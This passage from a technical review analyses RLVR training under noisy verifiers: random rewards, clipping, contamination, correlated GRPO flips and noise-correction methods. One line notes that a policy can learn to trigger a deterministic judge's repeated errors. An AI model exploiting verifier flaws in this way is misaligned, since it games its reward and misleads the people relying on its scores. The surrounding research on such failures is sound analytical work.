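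Shao and colleagues also rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong answer, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points. Every right answer was rejected, so J was negative, and the theory would predict a decline if the errors depended only on correctness. But the reward went to one particular wrong answer on each question, which breaks the independence assumption, so the experiment does not test the theory's prediction for negative J. Many of these wrong answers may have been close to the right one, so that mostly sound reasoning earned the reward. The model also had to produce an answer that the checker could read to earn any reward.

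### Clipping as an explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Suppose the limits for each token are 0.8 and 1.2 times its old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise at most to 1, or 1.11 times its old value, so it never reaches the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06. Both tokens can reach the lower limit. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but for high-probability tokens clipping cuts short only the downward moves, so on balance the model does more of what it already tends to do.

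This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' calculation that clipping changes the average training path only at second order in the learning rate. When J is clearly positive, the first-order effect of the rewards should dominate. When J = 0, the first-order effect is zero, so only the effect of clipping remains.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of these habits is writing Python code in its reasoning, though it cannot run the code. Before training, the model did this in 65.0% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%, an increase of a little under half the measured gain.

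Shao and colleagues supported this account by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. One OLMo2 model already wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those answers were correct, compared with 40.0% of its plain-language answers, so strengthening its existing habits would not help it.

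Shao and colleagues also removed clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. Repeated runs without clipping rose or fell depending on the random seed, which is the drift the theory predicts at J = 0. In the June 2025 version, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gain to clipping and warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvement in capability.

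### Memorized tests and strong models

A second explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training with random rewards and also tried inverted rewards, which have a J of −1. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

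Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, support the same conclusion. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised accuracy on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

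Contamination explains why the model has answers to recall, but not why random rewards make it recall them. Clipping could explain that, so both explanations may be right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to memorized answers. Its evidence for memorization is weaker than it appears, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could also have started getting the question right by switching to code.

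*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. As Gupta and Joshi summarize it, the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal, some models outside the Qwen family also improve, and the outcome depends on the strength of the starting model. In this view, random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible answers. The paper also states that its training problems do not overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems, which is the concern in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

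The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. So an accuracy gain under heavy noise does not show that the model learned from the verdicts. A run at J = 0 on the same model gives a baseline. With a perfect verifier, the model in the Python experiments gained 8.0 points, 7.4 of them above this baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500, but only 7.7 of them were above its baseline. Subtracting the baseline is approximate, since the effects of drift and learning from rewards may not add up. But without the subtraction, a test of 40% flips on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could suggest that training tolerates noise well even if the verdicts contributed nothing. The problem is widespread, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

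## Errors shared by all answers to a prompt

The noise model specifies how often a verifier misjudges right and wrong answers, but not whether it errs on one answer at a time or on a whole group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares answers within a group, so this difference matters even when the error rates are equal. Plesner and colleagues tested its effect by flipping test results in four patterns at the same rate.

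### Four ways to flip a grid of results

In their main experiments, a model writes 16 programs for each MBPP problem, and the training program runs each one on the problem's three unit tests. The results form a grid with 16 rows and three columns, where each cell holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A program's reward is the share of tests it passes. With a flip rate f, the four patterns are:

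- single results: each cell flips independently with probability f;
- whole answers: each row flips with probability f, which reverses all three results for that program;
- whole tests: each column flips with probability f, which reverses that test's result for all 16 programs;
- whole groups: the entire grid flips with probability f and otherwise stays intact.

In every pattern, any given cell has probability f of flipping. A cell with the value m therefore averages (1 − f)·m + f·(1 − m), which equals f + (1 − 2f)·m. The average of a sum does not depend on whether its parts vary together, so a program with a clean score of r earns on average

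E[r′] = f + (1 − 2f) · r

This is the straight line from the noise model with e₀ = e₁ = f and J = 1 − 2f. All four patterns rank policies in the same order. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation after the flips, and this step is not linear, so equal average rewards can produce unequal average advantages.

### Flipping a whole group

When the whole grid flips, a program that scored r scores 1 − r. The group's mean changes from r̄ to 1 − r̄, so the program's distance from the mean changes from r − r̄ to r̄ − r. The standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage changes sign. If A is the list of clean advantages, the noisy list A′ equals A with probability 1 − f and −A with probability f. Its average is

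E[A′] = (1 − f) · A + f · (−A) = (1 − 2f) · A

The factor is exactly J for every group, however many of its answers are right. Independent flips have no such constant factor.

In a group of eight answers scored 0 or 1, only one of which is right, the right answer's clean advantage is 2.65. If the verifier flips all eight scores together with probability f = 0.1, the right answer's average advantage falls to 2.12. If it flips each score independently with the same probability, the average falls to 1.86, because wrongly accepted answers often get the same reward as the right one and reduce its advantage.

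The two kinds of flip differ more in groups where all the answers deserve the same score. If 16 programs fail every test, flipping the whole group marks them all as passing, and the advantages remain zero. Flipping whole answers at f = 0.1 marks at least one of the 16 as passing in 81% of such groups, and dividing by the standard deviation then scales the error up to a full-size update. Groups of entirely correct programs have the same problem, and they become more common as the model improves.

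Flipping whole tests does even less harm when every program in a group passes either all three tests or none. If one test flips, the good programs score 2/3 and the bad ones 1/3, and the division restores the original advantages. The advantages reverse only if at least two tests flip, which happens in 2.8% of groups at f = 0.1, compared with 10% for whole-group flips.

More answers per prompt help average out independent errors, but not errors that reverse a whole group, because every answer in the group then carries the same error. Only more prompts, or repeated visits to the same prompt, can average those out. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size among the questions that no study has explored.

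### Results at a 10% flip rate

Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated them on 90 others, always with the unaltered tests. The table gives the highest average reward at any evaluation through step 259, with the number of training seeds in brackets. The second column is calculated from the noise model and is not a published result.

| Flip pattern, f = 0.1 | Chance that 16 total failures cause an update | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
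|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| Whole groups | 0% | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| Whole tests | 0% | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| Whole answers | 81% | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| Single results | 99% | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Before training, Qwen3 scored 0.487 and GLM4 scored 0.609. In both models, errors shared by the group lowered the score by about one point or less, while errors that differed between answers lowered it by three to five points. Random updates from uniform groups are a likely reason for the difference, though no experiment has isolated their effect. The two answer-level patterns rank in opposite orders in the two models, so the runs do not show which is worse.

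These runs are evidence against Lv and colleagues' expectation that independent flips would barely affect the final result. However, Lv and colleagues trained with PPO, which does not normalize rewards within a group.

### How much shared noise the model tolerated

Whole-group flips were tested most thoroughly. The next table averages evaluations of each Qwen3 8B run at two fixed steps late in training, 239 and 259, to avoid picking a result that was high by chance. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

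| Flip rate | J | Seeds | Average reward | Difference from clean, in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
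| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stays within one point up to 20% noise and reaches about two points at 30%. The intervals include larger losses, and they cover only the variation between training seeds, because every run used the same 90 validation problems, each worth 1.1 points.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that RLVR tolerates up to 15% noise with no significant loss, and Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats the 15% figure. The revised version does not give a threshold.

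The long training explains part of the tolerance. At 48 problems per step, 260 steps is about 33 passes through the training set. The experimenters drew new flips each time a problem came up, so at a 20% flip rate the model saw a typical problem flipped about seven times and unflipped about 26 times. Rad and colleagues, whose models lost a larger share of the clean gain, made only two passes.

At 40% noise, the model became less reliable but could still solve the problems. The share of problems solved on a single attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts peaked at 89.4% in both cases. These results come from two seeds.

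The checks outside this setting used single noisy runs. Qwen3 8B trained on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and rose from 54.0% to 60.0% on 198 others. With whole-group flips, it reached 60.4% at a 5% rate and 60.3% at 30%. These runs used a different algorithm, GSPO, which clips per answer instead of per token. On MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with clean rewards, so that model can be unstable without noise.

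The earlier version also suggested that mild noise might improve training by helping the policy escape poor solutions, and illustrated this on a small two-variable optimization problem. The revised appendix presents the idea as an untested hypothesis. The illustration added random numbers to the rewards rather than flipping a group's rewards, and the same number added to every reward would cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean.

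### Unequal rates with shared decisions

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. For each group, the program made two independent random decisions. With probability e₁, every pass became a failure. With probability e₀, every failure became a pass. Three outcomes are possible:

- neither error happens, with probability (1 − e₀)(1 − e₁), and the advantages are intact;
- both happen, with probability e₀e₁, and the advantages change sign;
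- exactly one happens, with probability e₀ + e₁ − 2e₀e₁, and every program gets the same score, so the advantages are zero.

The average advantage is [(1 − e₀)(1 − e₁) − e₀e₁] · A = (1 − e₀ − e₁) · A, so the factor is again J. With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the program keeps the advantages in 63% of groups, reverses them in 3% and erases them in 34%. A single shared decision with f = 0.2 has the same J of 0.6 but reverses the advantages in 20% of groups and erases none. The two-decision rule here has the same average advantage with less than half the variance.

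All three probabilities stay the same if e₀ and e₁ are swapped. A verifier with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives therefore gives the model the same mixture of signals as one with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives. This experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse, even with more runs.

The sweep covered 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates with one seed. Ten pairs of runs had the two rates swapped. The run with more false negatives scored higher in six of these pairs, and the run with more false positives did in three. The algebra leaves only chance as an explanation for these differences, so they are not evidence that false positives do more harm. The largest gap, 0.886 against 0.860, shows how far two runs can differ under identical noise. Independent flips, like those of Rad and colleagues, can separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

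### The format penalty and clipping

The penalty for missing code limits the simple scaling by J. A response without a properly marked block of Python code receives −0.25, and the flips do not change this penalty. In an intact group, a correct program scores 1.25 more than a response without code, and a program that fails every test scores 0.25 more. In a flipped group, the correct program scores 0.25 more and the failing program scores 1.25 more. The model therefore learns to return code with either kind of group.

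A flipped group that contains such a response is therefore not the exact negative of the clean group. In the two-decision experiment, the groups that would have been erased train the model's formatting instead. The swap argument still holds because the two ways of erasing a group produce almost identical advantages.

The penalty also makes the results harder to interpret. At e₀ = e₁ = 0.5 in the two-decision sweep, J is 0 and the flips remove all information about correctness on average. The best reward was still 0.781, about 70% of the way from the untrained score to the clean peak. With a single shared decision at f = 0.5, the average peak was 0.599. Peak scores overstate the performance of unstable runs, and the 0.781 combines two records of the same seed. Still, these scores suggest that much of the gain on MBPP can come from finishing a response in the required format. Plesner and colleagues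 saw early responses that used up their token budget before giving an answer, but did not measure how much of the improvement came from fixing this. As with Qwen2.5-Math, the total gain may therefore overstate how well training tolerates noise.

The other limit comes from clipping. At the first update on a batch, every token still has its old probability, and an intact group and its reversed copy change the policy in exactly opposite directions. Later updates on the same batch start from a policy that has already changed. Suppose a token's probability has risen to 1.4 times its old value, above the clipping threshold of 1.28, and its advantage is 1. The clipped objective is 1.28 if the group is intact and −1.4 if it is reversed. The two no longer cancel, and their sum of −0.12 becomes more negative as the probability rises further. Even at f = 0.5, the average update therefore moves the probabilities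 of such tokens back toward the permitted range.

These runs used Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so a gradient 60% as large does not necessarily produce a step 60% as long.

### Two language models as verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The trained Qwen3 8B model peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, although the smaller judge gave it much higher training rewards. Each result comes from one run.

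Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision (the share of accepted results that are correct). The earlier version of the paper concluded that designers should raise precision even if the verifier then rejects more correct answers. The revision withdraws that inference because precision, unlike J, also depends on the policy's accuracy. Each judge graded answers from the policy it had trained, so the smaller judge's low precision may be partly a result of poor training as well as a cause of it.

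The judges also ran at temperature 0, which makes their verdicts nearly deterministic. Their errors therefore tend to repeat, so the policy can learn to trigger them.

### Shared errors that persist

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model with rule-based checkers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Xin acknowledges that the difficulty of the prompts may explain part of the correlation.

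A group of eight can train the model differently from a group of two, despite the figure of 1.7. If a checker cannot parse the form of an answer and rejects every correct one in the group, all the verdicts are the same and the prompt contributes no update. This slows learning but does not train the model in the wrong direction.

Errors are more dangerous when they repeat, and a checker that cannot parse an answer will fail in the same way on the next pass. If Plesner and colleagues had chosen 20% of the problems once and reversed their rewards on all 33 passes, J would have been −1 on those problems. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) built a corruption of this kind for grade-school mathematics. A fixed rule selects about 20% of the prompts and reverses the order of the four rewards in each group, so that the best answer gets the lowest reward. The group's mean and standard deviation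 stay the same, so the corruption cannot be detected from either statistic.

A wrong answer key is a natural example of a repeated error shared by all answers to a prompt. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that models trained on truly incorrect answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data.

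## Correcting for known error rates

If e₀ and e₁ are known, a training program can use them to turn each verdict into an estimate of the answer's true correctness. This kind of correction helps in classification because unequal error rates move the best threshold. In RLVR with constant rates and a positive J, it does not change the best policy. Experiments have still found gains from correction, some of more than ten points, so those gains must have another cause.

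### The unbiased estimate

Wang and colleagues applied the algebra of Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss to rewards, and Cai and colleagues used it in the policy gradient under the name backward correction. It replaces the verdict r with

r̂ = (r − e₀)/J

Subtracting e₀ from the reward makes wrong answers average zero, and then dividing by J makes right answers average one. For the verifier with e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, an acceptance counts as 1.5 and a rejection as −0.17. A right answer then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

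The estimate is correct on average but noisier than the verdict, because dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J²:

Var(r̂) = q(1 − q)/J²

At 50% accuracy, the variance of the corrected reward is 0.67 with this verifier and 0.25 with a perfect one. If the verifier flips 40% of all verdicts, J is 0.2 and the variance is 6.25, 25 times the clean value. Wang and colleagues proved that a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples with corrected rewards as with true ones. Learning from uncorrected verdicts takes about as many samples as learning from corrected ones, because the correction, like a larger learning rate, recovers no information.

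Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the corrected reward with the raw one to limit the variance. They tested the correction on agents that collect a reward at every step, where e₀ can favour longer episodes. On five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%. Atari games vary in length, so these gains may not carry over to RLVR, where each answer gets one verdict.

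### A learning rate and a baseline

The estimate r̂ is a straight-line function of the verdict, with slope 1/J. Putting it into the plain policy gradient gives

Δθ = (η/J) · (1/G) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − e₀) · ∇_θ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

This is the uncorrected update with a learning rate of η/J instead of η and the constant e₀ subtracted from every reward. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, does not change the average update.

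If the program also subtracts the group's mean, e₀ drops out of each individual update as well:

r̂ᵢ − (group mean of r̂) = (rᵢ − r̄)/J

Only the factor 1/J remains, and the optimizer removes most of its effect. Cai and colleagues trained with AdamW, as did El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. AdamW rescales each step, so multiplying every reward by the same number barely changes the steps.

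The factor still affects how much the reward counts relative to the KL penalty. With Adam, correcting the rewards is nearly the same as leaving them uncorrected and lowering the penalty weight from β to J·β, the remedy described earlier. A designer could therefore tune β instead, without measuring either error rate.

### The forward correction

Dividing by a small J can make training unstable, and e₀ is often hard to measure. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second method, the forward correction, which uses only e₁. It multiplies ∇_θ log π_θ by e₁ if the verifier accepts the answer and by e₁ − 1 if the verifier rejects it. The table compares the three rewards for e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3.

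| Reward | Accepted | Rejected | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

The forward weights equal r − (1 − e₁), the verdict minus a constant. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is J times the clean gradient, using the fact that the weights average zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones. But the uncorrected verdict, or the verdict minus any other constant, gives the same expected update, so an estimate of e₁ isn't necessary for this result.

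The forward correction also keeps the factor J, which is the only bias in the uncorrected gradient. Cai and colleagues argue that this constant still matters in practice because of small batches, clipping, the KL penalty and the division of each answer's update by its length.

A baseline does change how much the updates fluctuate. If the size of ∇_θ log π_θ is unrelated to the verdict, the variance of an update with baseline b is proportional to

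q(1 − q) + (q − b)²

The constant baseline that minimizes the mean squared advantage is the current acceptance rate q, which the group mean estimates. The forward correction instead uses 1 − e₁, the acceptance rate of a policy that is always right. With the same verifier at 90% accuracy, it gives a mean squared advantage of 0.23, compared with 0.64 for no baseline. At 20% accuracy, it gives 0.40, compared with 0.22 for no baseline and 0.17 for the group mean. With these error rates, the forward correction is worse than no baseline below about 42% accuracy.

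The constant can change which answer scores higher when a verifier scores each step and the number of steps varies. In Cai and colleagues' versions of the two corrections for this case, the backward correction credits an answer with its number of right steps, whereas the forward correction subtracts J for each wrong step. If neither answer has a wrong step, one with three right steps scores higher than one with a single right step under the backward correction, but the two tie under the forward correction.

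### Normalization cancels both corrections

GRPO's normalization cancels any constant shift of the rewards and any scaling by a positive factor. Suppose the verifier with e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3 accepts four answers out of eight. The backward correction turns the verdicts into 1.5 and −0.17. Their mean is 0.67 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as without correction. The forward weights give the same result. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both point this out. A correction applied before normalization can change the advantages only if J is negative, in which case it reverses them.

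Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the corrected values directly as advantages. For the backward correction, they subtract the mean of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale rather than the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they neither subtract the group's mean nor divide by its standard deviation.

El Mansouri and colleagues work mainly with Dr. GRPO, the variant that drops the division, where the correction multiplies each advantage by 1/J. For ordinary GRPO, they divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier would have produced. The estimate starts from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part due to the verifier's errors:

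Z = Var(r̂) − [m · e₁(1 − e₁) + (1 − m) · e₀(1 − e₀)]/J²

Here m is the group's mean corrected reward, which estimates its accuracy. Z equals the true variance on average, but it fluctuates widely in their groups of five. With e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.1, one of their settings, m is zero when the verifier accepts one answer out of five, so the best guess is that the accepted answer is a false positive. But Z is also small in this case, and dividing by its square root makes the gap between accepted and rejected answers twice as large as in ordinary GRPO. In the other mixed groups, the gap is 15% to 26% larger than in ordinary GRPO.

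Z can also be negative. With rates of 0.02 and 0.392, which El Mansouri and colleagues measured for one reward model, Z is below zero whenever the verifier accepts four of five answers. That happens in 27% of groups in which all five answers are right. The program then replaces Z with a small positive number, and the size of the update depends on that number.

### Experiments by Cai and colleagues

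Cai and colleagues trained four models on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems, with groups of eight answers and a KL weight of 0.001. They measured single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, averaged over 16 samples and five random seeds. With synthetic error rates of e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.2 (J = 0.7), they report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards.

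In a harder test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format. It was 5% for safe formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without the required box, while e₀ was always 0.2. A hash of the problem and the answer determined whether the verdict was flipped, so the same answer to the same problem always received the same verdict.

| Training | Average accuracy, one attempt | At least one success in eight attempts |
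|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 39.7% |
| Uncorrected | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% | 43.6% |

The uncorrected model ended up worse than before training. The noise alone does not explain this, since the verifier accepts right answers far more often than wrong ones in both safe formats (J = 0.75) and risky ones (J = 0.35). The corrections cannot have removed the format-dependent errors, because they use one pair of rates for every answer and so give an accepted decimal and an accepted fraction the same reward.

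Uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's scores on general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, and its score on a set of grade-school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Models trained with clean or corrected rewards stayed within about a point of their starting scores. The drop is surprising because a J of 0.7 should slow learning, not reduce general knowledge. In the Python experiments of Rad and colleagues, a model trained at the same J finished only 2.2 points behind the clean run. The uncorrected runs of Cai and colleagues look unstable, and some reported gains may reflect a weak baseline.

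They also tested real verifiers. The main one was a rule-based checker that compares final answers. In a procedure they call appeals, a small language model named TinyV rechecked 10% of the answers the checker had rejected. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
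| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The corrected models beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. On the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, two of the four models gained (2.9 and 1.3 points) and two lost slightly (0.2 and 0.9 points). In a further test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method scored 33.5%, compared with 30.7% for a stronger rule-based checker.

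### Estimating the rates

The appeals also supply the estimate of e₁. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and TinyV rechecks 70 of the 700 rejections. If TinyV overturns nine of them, scaling up gives an estimated 90 false negatives among all 700. The estimate of e₁ is then 90/(90 + 300), or 23%. The program smooths these estimates over successive training steps.

The calculation assumes that the rule-based checker accepts no wrong answers and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a verdict. The published statistics cast doubt on the second assumption. In the run with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, TinyV rechecked 9.3% of all answers and overturned 27% of the verdicts it reviewed. At the stated recheck rate of 10%, the checker must have rejected about 93% of answers, and the estimated e₁ is about 0.78, which would mean that the checker rejected nearly four out of five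 right answers. More likely, TinyV accepted many wrong ones. When Cai and colleagues compared two verifiers on 500 answers, the language-model verifier wrongly accepted 168, while the rule-based one wrongly rejected 52 and accepted no wrong answers.

Such an error does little harm, because any constant baseline preserves the direction of the average update. It may even have helped. An estimate of 0.78 gives a baseline of 0.22, whereas a realistic e₁ would give about 0.8. The lower baseline is much closer to the actual acceptance rate of 7%, and by the variance formula above, it cuts the random part of the updates to about a seventh of what the higher one would give.

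Cai and colleagues also deliberately gave the corrections wrong error rates. Accuracy barely changed under the forward correction, as expected if e₁ only sets a baseline. Under the backward correction, accuracy dropped when they overestimated the rates. With the true J at 0.7, overestimating one rate by 0.1 makes the rewards only 17% larger, and Adam should mostly cancel that change. They attribute the drop to amplified variance, but a larger scale alone should not lower accuracy this much.

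El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both rates before training. They set aside 20% of the training set, about 1,494 problems, introduced mistakes into half of the reference solutions, and counted how often a reward model accepted the altered solutions and rejected the intact ones. They calculate that a sample of this size estimates J to within roughly 18% to 24% at 95% confidence. The policy's own mistakes may look different from the altered solutions, so the reward model's error rates during training may differ from the estimates by more than that. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that wrong estimates only multiply the corrected reward by a constant, which amounts to a different learning rate.

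Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates from repeated observations of the same action, treating the most common reward as the true one. This suits a noisy sensor but fails for a rule-based checker, which gives the same wrong verdict every time and would appear to make no errors.

### Experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models with Dr. GRPO for ten passes through GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a KL weight of 0.01 and no limit on how much an update could change a probability. They flipped each verdict independently and corrected for the flips using the true error rates. The table gives final accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

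| e₀ | e₁ | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.33% | | 65.69% | |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11% | 71.78% | 60.11% | 70.55% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40% | 71.17% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92% | 70.58% | 52.99% | 68.51% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21% | 68.31% | 50.18% | 54.66% |
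| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38% | 56.34% | 34.98% | 38.53% |

Without correction, the loss reached 30.7 points for Llama at J = 0.1. The smallest loss, 0.2 points, came from a larger Llama model on a harder set of problems, at J = 0.3. The correction helped in every row, by up to 15.5 points. It also helped all three larger models tested on the harder problems, by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

In three rows, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer, and Wang and colleagues had earlier attributed similar results to extra exploration. The average corrected update is the same as the clean one, so any real advantage would have to come from the added randomness. These are single runs, so the differences could also be due to chance.

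As the paper argues, correcting the rewards and then dividing them by their standard deviation should leave the advantages unchanged, so its GRPO experiments give a rough measure of how much results vary by chance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected, ordinary normalization | Corrected, divided by √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic flips, e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.1 | 75.73% | 75.44% | 77.88% |
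| Reward model trained on Mistral data | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath reward model | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

By the paper's own algebra, the runs in the first two columns are the same experiment, so they should differ only by chance. In the second row they differ by 3.65 points, a drop that El Mansouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that correcting the mean without the variance does harm. The gains from the full method, between 2.2 and 2.8 points, are smaller than this gap, though all three are in the same direction.

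With Dr. GRPO and the two real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B with the AceMath model, from 52.52% to 59.21%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, accuracy was about 9% without the correction, which added 1.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.1 for Llama-3.2-1B.

A shorter experiment restored clipping, using Llama-3.2-1B and Dr. GRPO for 50 training steps. The table shows the results with PPO's usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

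| J | Neither | Correction only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.30% | 58.01% | 56.95% | 60.95% |
| 0.5 | 47.04% | 52.78% | 53.79% | 58.81% |
| 0.3 | 41.77% | 47.40% | 48.52% | 56.18% |

Clipping alone, which uses no information about the verifier, did about as well as the correction alone. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping cannot replace the correction, since adding the correction to clipping gained 4.0 to 7.7 points. But with tighter clipping limits, the correction gained about one point at J = 0.7 and 0.5 and lost 1.2 points at J = 0.3. Part of the correction's benefit in the main runs may therefore come from reducing the instability of training without clipping.

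### Where the gains can come from

Theory predicts a lasting benefit from a constant correction only through the KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed β, GRPO settles at a lower accuracy on noisy rewards than on clean ones. They conclude that noise prevents the policy from reaching the clean optimum however long it trains. But with their β of 0.01, a J of 0.1 and a reference accuracy of 20%, their formula gives fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred million. The trained model in that setting was wrong more than half the time, so the runs ended far from the point the theorem describes.

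The penalty may still slow a real model's training. The formula assumes that the policy can raise the probability of right answers without changing anything else. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so a gain in accuracy can bring many other changes, and the penalty applies to all of them. Correcting the rewards makes the penalty smaller relative to the reward. One could test this explanation by training on uncorrected verdicts with the penalty weight lowered to J·β, but neither paper reports such a run.

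For Cai and colleagues, the penalty is a weaker explanation for the gain, because their β is ten times smaller. Their corrected runs also skip the division by the group's standard deviation, which their uncorrected runs keep. That division gives extra weight to groups in which a single answer is accepted, and on hard problems many of those acceptances are false positives. With e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, the backward correction gives such a group about a third less weight, relative to an evenly split group, than GRPO does. Dr. GRPO on raw verdicts would reduce the weight by the same amount, so the gain may come from dropping the division and not from knowing the error rates. The five variants in the synthetic experiment do not include this control.

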